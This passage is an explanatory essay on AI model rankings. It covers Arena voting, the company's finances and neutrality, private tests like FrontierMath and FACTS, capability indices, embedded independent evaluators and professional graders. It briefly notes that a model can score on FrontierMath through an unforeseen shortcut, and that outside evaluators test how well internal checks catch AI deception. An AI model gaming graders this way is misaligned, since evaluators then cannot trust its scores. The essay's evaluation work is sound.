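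Real differences can also cancel out in an average. If model A wins 60% of battles on half of the prompts and model B wins 60% on the other half, they tie overall. Similarly, Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth overall on Arena in November but first in the creative writing category, with a score of 1,525, while Carbon led on software by a single point. Differences in taste have the same effect. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, more than half of users were better off with a model other than the average favourite.

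The leading models' close scores on the text leaderboard are good evidence that most visitors can use any of them for most of what they ask, but weak evidence that the models are equally able. For code or other specialised work, the close scores may mainly reflect how little a voter can check by reading. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk that draws on Arena's data, Gostev (2026) says that models still do badly at satisfying expert users, despite their rising scores.

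### Are voters becoming harder to please?

Even if an arena finds prompts that separate the models, its voters might change. People used to good answers may become more critical, or may stop noticing differences that once impressed them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* by examining how voters judged unchanged models.

They took the public record of Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept the 1,260,967 battles between two "frozen" models. These were either dated versions that developers publish as fixed or models with fixed, downloadable weights. There were 106 of them, in 2,231 pairings. The analysis gives every pairing its own baseline and estimates how the votes on it changed from month to month:

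$$\text{BothBad} = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta \times \text{months} + \text{error}$$

Here BothBad is 1 if the voter called both answers bad and 0 otherwise, $\alpha_{\text{pair}}$ is the baseline for that pair of models, and $\beta$ is the monthly change. Each pair has its own baseline, so the arrival of better or worse models can't affect the estimate. The researchers repeated the calculation for the other kinds of vote.

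| Outcome | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

"Both are bad" averaged 17.1% of votes, so a rise of 1.71 percentage points a month is fast. The rise is visible even without a regression. Fourteen model pairs had at least 50 votes in mid-2023 and at least 50 in 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes went up in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

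Meanwhile, the models on the site improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet across all battles, voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%), so their standards had risen roughly as fast as the models had improved.

#### Did the voters change, or the questions?

Chen and colleagues checked the other possible explanations for the rise. It was still 1.30 points a month on easy, single-turn English prompts, where it should have disappeared if the cause was people asking harder questions. It was 1.16 points a month among models whose answers stayed the same length. If developers had quietly changed how they ran a fixed model, the length of its answers would probably have changed. The rise also continued during periods when the site's design did not change.

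Many voters can be followed over time because the record includes a scrambled form of their network address. Those who appeared over at least a month became more likely to reject both answers, by 1.90 points a month. When the same address judged the same pair more than a month later, the rise was 2.30 points, though this comes from only 11,642 votes. Newcomers also became harsher, with first votes 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later they arrived. Meeting an unusually strong model in one battle didn't make a voter harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rise slowly, with experience of AI in general.

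Differences between prompts remain the main source of doubt. The data include labels for each prompt but not its text, so two prompts labeled easy could still differ a good deal, and the labels explain only a small part of how people voted. The researchers calculate, however, that unrecorded differences between prompts would have to matter many times more than all the recorded ones to explain the whole rise. An address can also stand for a household or an office rather than one person, and the data can't show whether voters wanted better answers or had learned to spot more faults.

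#### Did they still prefer the same models?

The last row of the table matters most for a ranking. In 2024, voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end of the seven and a half months as at the beginning. The stronger model's share of these votes could have drifted by at most about 2 points in either direction, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when votes were few and the models mostly small, and then settled 4 to 6 points below where it had started.

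This steadiness was measured on models that were fairly far apart. The study counted only pairs with a gap of at least 20 points, and on average the stronger model won two thirds of the decisive votes, a lead of about 120 points. Voters who can reliably tell such models apart may still be guessing between two that are 5 points apart. The data also end two years before the leaderboards of 2026, where scores are close together.

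Rising standards can also affect the scores through the way "both are bad" votes are counted. Chen and colleagues count each one as half a win for each model. Under that rule, a model that wins two thirds of decisive votes leads by about 75 points when 64% of votes are decisive, but by only 58 when half are. The gap narrows even though nobody has changed their mind about which model is better, and the order of the two stays the same.

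### How long can votes keep separating models?

A fixed test has a maximum score, so it can no longer distinguish the best models once they come close to it. Models reached that point on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in September 2026, when they solved nearly all of it. An arena has no maximum score, because a visitor can prefer one excellent answer to another, and the 2024 data suggest that these preferences persist even as people become harder to satisfy. The top arena score rose from 1,507 to 1,527 in the autumn of 2026, after hardly moving for half a year.

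An arena can run short of votes. If the gap between the leading models halves, the arena needs four times as many votes to separate them, and it has only a few weeks or months to collect them before the next versions arrive. More visitors would help, but choosing tasks on which models differ helps far more. A 172-point gap shows up in about 20 battles. In that same September week, two new entries on the web-page leaderboard finished 74 and 109 points above the previous leader, and a few thousand votes were more than enough to establish those differences. An arena for ordinary chat can therefore keep sorting models into broad groups for as long as people use it, while the contest for first place moves to longer tasks whose results voters can try out.

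Chen and colleagues suggest permanently keeping some unchanged models in the battles to help anyone who also wants to know whether the answers are good enough. When they corrected each unchanged model's record using the trend in other models' battles, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Arena would have to give up some battles between new models, and so far it has tended to let old models disappear.

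## Who pays for arenas, and who still relies on them?

Every vote costs an arena money, because two models must each write an answer before anyone can choose between them. Visitors pay nothing for those answers, and at Arena they can also chat with the same models without voting. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, counted over 700 million conversations by June 2026 in the thank-you note *$100M in eight months*, or eight or nine for every vote.

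Rival sites also offer free use of models in exchange for votes. Scale AI, a company that sells human-labelled data to AI developers, opened an arena called SEAL Showdown in September 2025 and did not pay its voters. In Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), one of Scale's product managers said that people saw taking part as a perk because it gave them free use of models that typically cost hundreds of dollars a month.

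This offer should lose some of its appeal as cheap models become good enough for everyday requests. Arena shows no sign of this yet. It reported over 3 million monthly users in September 2025 and over 10 million monthly visitors the following June. But more visitors mean higher costs. In the interview summarised in Web Directions' *[State of Evals] LMArena’s $1.7B Vision*, Angelopoulos calls the public leaderboard a "charity" and a loss leader, meaning a product a company gives away to attract customers for something else.

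### What developers buy

When LMArena's founders announced their company in April 2025, they admitted that they hadn't fully worked out the business model. They knew that AI companies wanted an outside service to evaluate models during development, and that September they began selling one, called AI Evaluations. Model developers, and businesses that build on other companies' models, pay for a study of how a model performs with Arena's visitors. LMArena promises to deliver the results by an agreed date, with a representative sample of the feedback so that the customer can check the results. According to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile written for investors, the price depends on how many battles, votes and prompts the customer uses.

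Customers also want data to improve their models. When LMArena raised money in January 2026, it said "diverse, fresh, and expert-level data" was in heavy demand.

In October 2026, Arena trained image generators on five million of its own votes, combined with scores from rubrics (written lists of criteria). One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. The rubrics may explain part of the rise. Even so, this is better evidence that arena data can lift a model on the arena itself than the earlier experiment with a small Cohere model, because that experiment relied on GPT-4o's verdicts instead of human votes. Outsiders have far less data. Between May 2025 and January 2026, LMArena's visitors cast about 50 million votes, and the company released about 145,000 battles to the public.

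### From student project to $3.1 billion

| Date | Event | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The founders announce a company | | |
| May 2025 | It raises $100 million | about $600 million | none |
| September 2025 | It starts selling evaluations | | |
| January 2026 | It raises $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| June 2026 | | | $100 million |
| October 2026 | It raises $200 million | $3.1 billion | over $100 million |

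The May 2025 valuation is inferred from SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), which reports that it tripled over the next seven months. The University of California, where the project began, co-led the January round through its investment arm.

Annualised revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year. A rate of $100 million means that customers were spending about $8.3 million a month, not that Arena had earned $100 million. Angelopoulos acknowledges that this income is not recurring (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Customers pay for the tests they use, so revenue falls as soon as they order fewer. The rate more than tripled between December and June. In October, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) still put it only at more than $100 million, so its growth since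 June is unclear.

In January, investors valued Arena at about 57 times its annualised revenue, compared with roughly 20 times for Scale AI and Mercor, which Sacra uses as comparisons. By October the multiple had fallen to at most 31. Arena will have to sell much more to justify even that, and the companies with the largest budgets for testing models are also the ones at the top of its leaderboard.

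### Can Arena be neutral about its customers?

In a podcast, TechCrunch asked the founders whether it is a conflict of interest to take money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic while ranking their models. Khosla Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners, which jointly led the October round, have also backed some of these labs. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025.

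Arena also competes on its own agent leaderboard. It offers a router called Max, a program that passes each job to one of several models. In October it advertised Max's results on that leaderboard, along with a cost 37% lower than that of the top models.

Arena replies that its scores are calculated from the public's votes with published code, and that nobody can pay to be listed or removed. It has promised to evaluate every public model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It also argues that its business depends on being trusted. This argument is somewhat convincing, because Arena's customers compete with one another. If OpenAI suspected that Arena favoured Google, it could take its money elsewhere, and it has enough test results of its own to notice if Arena's scores looked wrong.

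A university laboratory that never buys an evaluation has no such leverage. Fear of losing trust also restrains Arena only where somebody could detect a bias. Sacra compares Arena to Nielsen, which measures American television audiences. Nielsen takes money from the broadcasters it measures, but it also sells its figures to advertisers, who overpay if it exaggerates an audience. The businesses that buy evaluations to decide which model to use are Arena's nearest equivalent to those advertisers. Arena's conflict of interest weakens as more of its revenue comes from them.

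Favouring a customer wouldn't require changing a single vote. Arena decides which votes to filter out, how often each model appears, when to retire it, and whether the default ranking corrects for style or includes fact-checking. When the top ten are a few points apart, any of these decisions can change their order. No evidence has come to light that Arena has made one to please a customer, but outsiders can check only some of its work:

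| Part of the ranking | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The calculation that turns battles into scores | All of it, by running Arena-Rank |
| Past scores | All of them, in a published history |
| The votes behind today's scores | The fraction that Arena releases |
| The filtering of votes | A description of the main filters |
| The scores of unreleased models | Nothing, unless the developer publishes them |

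Arena-Rank starts from a finished table of battles. LMArena deliberately kept data preparation separate, so running Arena-Rank can't reveal whether that preparation was fair. The score history that Arena has published covers ten arenas and goes back to May 2023. It doesn't include individual votes, so readers can see that a model's score suddenly jumped, but not why.

Arena nevertheless concludes in its policy that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data", which is true only of the arithmetic.

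The site was more open as a university project, when its code was in a public repository called FastChat. The team stopped maintaining FastChat after it formed the company. In May 2025, Arena promised to release all the votes so that outsiders could reproduce the leaderboard. In its FAQ, it gives privacy and methodological reasons for not publishing full conversations. Privacy is a good reason to withhold people's chats, but a much weaker one for withholding a list of which model beat which. Arena may have other reasons, since a complete list would help manipulators plan and would give away part of what it sells. It could address both concerns by letting an independent auditor rerun the calculation in confidence.

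The public also can't easily tell how much of its voting serves private customers. Arena guarantees that at least 20% of battles will be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

### Who still uses the scores?

Developers' spending is the clearest evidence that they still value arena votes. They also test important models on the site before release. OpenAI tested GPT-5 there under the name "summit", and Google tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as "nano-banana".

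Arena has long scheduled its scores around product launches. Its March 2024 policy let developers request a model's score a day before the public saw it (LMSYS, 2024). Under the current rules, a model that debuts on Arena can have a preliminary score on the leaderboard from the first day, so its developer can include the score in the announcement.

A model's presence on a leaderboard doesn't show that its developer cares about the result. Meta's Muse Wonder joined Arena's agent leaderboard on 14 October 2026, according to Arena's changelog, two days after Meta introduced it. But Arena can test any public model, and once it has started, it won't stop at the developer's request. A score quoted in a launch announcement is better evidence, though developers choose what to quote. Meta had a reason to advertise Llama 4's 1,417 points, while Anthropic had much less reason to lead with votes for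 Claude Fable 5.2, which improved far more at freelance projects than in arena votes. How often developers quote arena scores therefore depends partly on how much they trust the arena and partly on how well their models did.

Others rely on the leaderboard without needing to believe it is accurate. News sites reprint it every week because it has a new leader every few months. Prediction markets use it to settle bets, so they need the ranking to be published on time, whether or not the top model is really the best.

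### The business can outlast the ranking, or the reverse

Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely downloadable models, closed its widely used Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025, though the company itself stayed in business. The leaderboard had tested more than 13,000 open models on fixed sets of questions since 2023. By mid-2024 the best models' scores had bunched together near the top and some models showed signs of contamination, so Hugging Face switched to harder tests. When it closed the leaderboard, its maintainers thought the tests had fallen behind what models could do and that the rankings might encourage developers to work on the wrong improvements.

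Customers pay Arena for the same votes that produce its public ranking, which gives it a reason to keep going that Hugging Face's leaderboard lacked. Those customers don't need the ranking to be right. A developer choosing between two versions of its own model can get a fair comparison of them even if the ranking misplaces half of the other 400 models.

Closer scores may even increase Arena's sales, because similar models take more votes to tell apart and Arena charges by volume. But customers eventually stop paying for comparisons when the difference is too small to be worth the price.

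Arena is also becoming less dependent on its original method, blind votes between two chat answers. It announced its October funding together with an index of how well models follow people's intentions, which it built from records of agents at work. The company could do well for years while the votes become a small part of what it sells.

Votes could also remain informative after the money to collect them runs out. The largest developers have far more users than any arena and can show them two answers to compare inside their own products. If developers preferred those private comparisons, Arena's revenue would fall quickly, and the free leaderboard would be an obvious place to cut spending.

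An arena can run without money from developers, though on a smaller scale. Compar:IA, the French government's arena, has a budget that doesn't depend on the companies whose models it ranks. The study of its data described earlier had about 2,400 decisive votes per model on average, which gives a score a margin of error of about 14 points either way. That is precise enough to sort models into broad groups but not to determine which of the leaders is first. Scale's arena has the same conflict of interest as arenas funded by developers, since Meta, whose models compete in such rankings, bought a large stake in Scale in June 2025.

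## Could private tests replace arenas?

Developers can tune their models for an arena partly because they see so many of its prompts. The owner of a private test set keeps its questions secret from developers. If the owner also has a correct answer to every question, it can score a new model without waiting for thousands of votes.

### How a private test works

Specialists write the questions for a private test, each with one correct answer, and other people check them. The test's owner usually publishes some of the questions so that outsiders can see what the test is like, and hides the rest. To test a model, the owner sends it the hidden questions, compares its replies with the stored answers and publishes only the score.

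FrontierMath is a set of 338 original maths problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the model can reason at length and run Python code, and must finish by submitting a short program that produces its answer. Epoch AI runs the program and checks the result, giving one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Nobody has to read the model's working, so marking is quick and consistent, but a model can also earn the point by a shortcut that the problem's author didn't foresee.

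The weak point of a private test is that its questions must be sent to the developers of most leading models, because those models run only on the developers' servers. A developer doesn't receive the answers, but it could save the questions, solve them and train its next model on the results. The test's owner can ask developers not to keep the questions but usually can't check whether they comply. It can avoid the problem only with downloadable models, which it can run on its own computers.

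An owner that has published part of its test can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on the two parts. A model that saw the published questions in training should do better on them than on the hidden ones. Some difference will also arise by luck. If the model answers a share $p$ of all questions correctly, and there are $n_1$ published questions and $n_2$ hidden ones, then 95% of chance differences fall within

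$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

If a model gets half the questions right, chance alone can produce a gap of about 4 percentage points between its scores on the public and hidden parts of a test with 1,000 questions in each part, or 20 points with 50 in each. Comparing the scores also assumes that both parts are equally hard, which the test's owner can check with models released before the questions came out. The comparison can't detect a leak of the hidden part, because both scores would then rise together.

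### FACTS

In December 2025, Google launched FACTS, four tests of whether models get facts right. One consists of trivia questions that the model must answer from memory, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The others cover web search, questions about images, and answers based on a supplied document. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, owns the hidden questions, runs the models, and publishes the results.

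To make the trivia test in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) began with questions that reflect what many people want to know, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro find the answers by searching the web. Five open-weight models then tried the questions without search, and the researchers kept only the questions that all five got wrong. Three people checked each remaining question and answer. Half of the final 2,104 questions are public and half are hidden.

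With that many questions, Kaggle could detect an unfair advantage of four or five points on the public half. But Cheng and colleagues report only the average of the two halves, so readers can't compare them. Averaging also lets contamination raise the score. A model that would get 60% without contamination but had memorised every public answer would score 80%.

Kaggle is part of Google, whose models came first and second. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 62.1%, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 with 61.8%. There is no evidence that Google trained its models on the hidden questions, and it probably lowered its models' scores by dropping every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. But Gemini models did most of the marking, and outsiders have to trust that one part of Google keeps the questions from another.

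The owner's choices affect the ranking even if everyone is honest. On the trivia test in FACTS, OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-5 by 57.0% to 55.7%, although GPT-5 is well ahead on FACTS as a whole. o3 ranks higher on trivia because the main score counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions, compared with 1.9% for o3. When they did answer, GPT-5 was right more often (64.3% against 58.2%), so someone who would rather hear "I don't know" than a false answer might prefer the opposite order on trivia.

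### Who could see FrontierMath?

More than 60 mathematicians helped create FrontierMath, which Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Many of them didn't know that an AI company was paying for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 original problems, owned them, and could see nearly all the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which set a record on the test.

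The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician. He believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test on problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

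Epoch AI then built up a held-out portion. By the time of GPT-5.4, as Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* sets out, OpenAI had access to the following:

| Part of the test | Problems | Statements OpenAI could see | Solutions OpenAI could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (undergraduate to early research level) | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 (research level) | 48 | 28 | 28 |

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. With only 53 held-out solutions, a difference of up to 15 points could easily be luck. On Tier 4 the difference went the other way, with the model solving 7 of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 11 of the 20 that it couldn't. By an exact test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. Neither result suggests that OpenAI cheated, but the held-out sets are too small to rule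 out a moderate advantage.

### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025 because models were catching up with the first three tiers. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of it, typically spending several weeks on a piece of research and condensing it into one problem with a checkable answer. Epoch AI warned that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades. The scores since then come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, its GPT-5.4 report, and 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site:

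| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | corrected | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | corrected | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | corrected | 97.6% |

GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. It also solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved if any model has ever succeeded in any attempt, so saturation doesn't mean that one model can reliably solve every problem.

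OpenAI's access to the test can't explain most of this rise, because Anthropic had no such access and its Claude Fable 5 still solved 37 of the 41 problems. Keeping a test secret stops models from reciting answers, but they still get better at mathematics, and Tier 4 went from nearly impossible to nearly finished in only fourteen months. The ranking at the top of such a test depends on very few questions, with three problems separating Fable 5 from GPT-6 Astra.

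Part of the jump after GPT-5.4 came from correcting the test. Epoch AI had earlier written, in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, that it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. OpenAI later found more errors than expected, and Epoch AI began an audit in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems and mathematicians reviewed them. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If all 19 had wrong stored answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original Tier 4.

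Public tests have errors too, but anyone who doubts a question can look it up and complain. Only Epoch AI and OpenAI could read most of FrontierMath, and the errors lasted a year and a half. Epoch AI published twelve sample problems, which show outsiders what kind of test it is but are little evidence of the accuracy of the other 326.

### Tests that renew their questions

One way to avoid contamination is to replace the questions faster than developers can train on them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but the flaws were old enough that the model might have read about them in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* therefore describes a second version built from flaws of the previous three months, June to August 2026. That deals with memorisation, but OpenAI both wrote this version and ran it on its own model.

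Epoch AI's newest test doesn't need secrecy, because nobody knew the answers when it began. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents the test's 68 problems, which were posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and were all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked those he considered both important and hard. The model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

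GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved five at a total cost of over $220,000, a result Epoch AI rightly kept separate from the score. A test separates models only when its difficulty is near their ability, so this one can't yet rank the four that scored zero. It leaves room for at least months of improvement, and possibly years.

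The answers will leak eventually, because mathematicians publish solutions. By late 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, according to Epoch AI's page for the test. Epoch AI's remedy is to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the remainder. If all 17 were dropped, the 51 left would probably be the harder ones. A model's score would then fall even though the model hadn't changed, so only scores on the same list of problems are comparable.

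The owner of any renewed test must keep paying people to write or find questions, and must rerun older models on each new edition to learn whether a higher score means a better model or an easier test. An arena gets new questions free from its visitors. It also mostly avoids the problem of comparing scores across editions, because both models in a battle answer the same prompt.

### Combining many tests

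Because individual tests wear out, some organisations merge them into an index. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a formula much like Bradley-Terry, except that each model's opponents are tests instead of other models. It gives each model $m$ an ability $C_m$, and each test $t$ a difficulty $D_t$ and a slope $a_t$, which measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones:

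$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_t(C_m-D_t)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The computer chooses the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can therefore be rated on the same scale even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. When the top models all score near the maximum on one test, harder tests distinguish them.

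An index hides differences between subjects, just as an arena's overall score does. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee, September 2026) reported overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A different choice of tests can also change the order. That same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the two models equal scores on its own combined index.

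Problems with the underlying scores, including errors in a test like FrontierMath, also affect an index. Sometimes the same model gets two very different scores on one test. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) compared two ways of running ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar settings. The lower score came from the standard software that the test's organisers use for every developer's models, and the higher one from a custom adapter. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quoted 99.9%. Both numbers may be correct, but they measure different things, and whoever compiles an index has to pick one.

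### Can outsiders check from the inside?

An independent evaluator could work on the developer's premises if the developer can't be trusted with the questions and the test's owner can't observe what happens inside the company. Two companies began to allow this in late 2026, but for safety assessments, not rankings.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, were receiving access similar to an employee's. They have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. It can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, but it can't veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent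 chez Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception.

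In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting without being forced to, but agreed that the pilot falls short of the promise.

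Evaluators with deep access could answer the main objections to private tests. They could run hidden questions on a machine that the developer's researchers can't read, search the training data for copies of those questions, and confirm that the company tested the same model it sells. A fair ranking would require this access at every developer on equal terms, but the arrangements so far cover two American companies and differ from each other. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that access isn't enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat. If an evaluator reports only a conclusion, readers can't check it, even if they trust the evaluator.

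### A buyer's own test

A simpler option for a company choosing a model is to test the candidates on its own work. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the makers of the coding agent Devin said in OpenAI's announcement that the model achieved the best results on their internal testing benchmark. Nobody outside can check that result, and a developer will naturally quote its happiest customers. But the makers of Devin can still use the benchmark to find which model works best in their product, without having to convince anyone else.

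Suppose an insurer tests two models on 200 old claims for which it knows the right decision. Model A gets 150 right and model B gets 140. They are both right or both wrong on 170 claims, so the comparison depends on the other 30, of which A gets 20 right and B gets 10. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. The insurer would be wise to test more claims before paying much extra for A, but it already has evidence about how the models handle its own claims, which no public ranking could provide.

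Developers also have little reason to tune a model for one insurer's claims, even if they could obtain them, because a good result would bring no public recognition. That makes a buyer's test harder to game than an arena or a famous private test. But the test applies only to that buyer. An insurer's results give a hospital little help in choosing a model, and a person who uses a chatbot for recipes and letters won't build a test at all.

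### What only the person asking can judge

Private tests already work better than votes for questions with checkable answers. FrontierMath's marking program will catch an error in a long calculation that an arena voter may miss, provided that the stored answer is right.

A request to make an email less stiff has no single correct answer that a private test could store. The test's owner could write a model reply, but the test would then measure how closely other replies match the owner's taste. Hired judges or an automated grader would still have to guess what the person asking wanted.

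Test writers also have to decide in advance what to ask. Google chose trivia questions that reflect what people search for, and Epoch AI chose problems that mathematicians find interesting. Neither test would show that users had started asking for something new, or that a model had become tiresome to talk to. People reading a private test's results see only the score, whereas visitors to an arena can make requests that no test writer thought of and read both answers before voting.

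## Could expert judges replace the crowd?

Experts can grade work that has no single right answer, which a private test can't, and they should catch mistakes that ordinary voters miss. How much this would change a ranking depends on how often experts disagree with the crowd and with one another.

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS took 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo, hid the models' names, and asked two experts to pick the better answer after checking the facts with a search engine. Each choice took three to five minutes. The experts were Berkeley graduate students, so they were careful readers more than specialists in medicine or law.

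The crowd agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance because both groups usually preferred GPT-4 Turbo. In the Llama battles, visitors chose GPT-4 Turbo 81.2% of the time and the first expert chose it 89.4% of the time. If their choices had been unrelated, they would have matched in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 of the battles, or about 75%. The table compares each published agreement rate with the rate expected by chance, ignoring ties.

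| | Llama 2 13B: agreement | By chance | GPT-3.5 Turbo: agreement | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and first expert | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Crowd and second expert | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

In the Llama battles, the crowd agreed with the first expert no more often than it would have by chance, while the two experts agreed with each other much more often. In the GPT-3.5 battles, the second expert agreed more often with the crowd than with the first expert. Estimates from samples this small can be off by about six points, and the study supports crowd voting less strongly than its main figures suggest.

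Chiang and colleagues thought the experts disagreed mostly over prompts with no right answer, and that the crowd's extra disagreements came mostly from missed factual errors. The experts and the crowd ranked the models in the same order, but the experts chose GPT-4 Turbo more often, 83% to 89% of the time, compared with 76% to 81% for the crowd.

### Professionals judging their own line of work

GDPval, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, has lawyers judge legal work and nurses judge nursing work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

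For 220 of these tasks, a professional from the same occupation reads the request and files, ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explains the ranking. OpenAI had each model try every task three times and had three people compare each attempt with a human professional's work. The graders could sometimes guess the source of a piece of work because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

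In the first GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work that matched or beat the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's results tables for GPT-6 Astra, launched that September, did not include GDPval.

Professionals care about presentation too. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work, chiefly for formatting errors, raised its win rate by five points. Poor presentation is a real fault in professional work, but Arena defends its voters' preference for well-presented answers on much the same grounds.

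Pairs of GDPval graders agreed only 71% of the time. OpenAI also showed other professionals the cases in which GPT-5 had lost, and they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings. If every disagreement were due to a random mistake, each grader would be wrong about 18% of the time, and a model whose work was always better would win only about 82% of comparisons. Graders probably make fewer mistakes when one piece of work is clearly better, so 82% is not a firm limit. Still, GPT-5.5's score of 84.9%, which includes ties, may be close to the highest possible with this method.

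### Physicians' standards in writing

In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, physicians write down once what a good answer should contain, and a program then grades every model against their list. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese test, HealthBench involved 262 physicians and has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. The criteria include accuracy, safety, clear communication and sending people to a doctor when they need one, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*.

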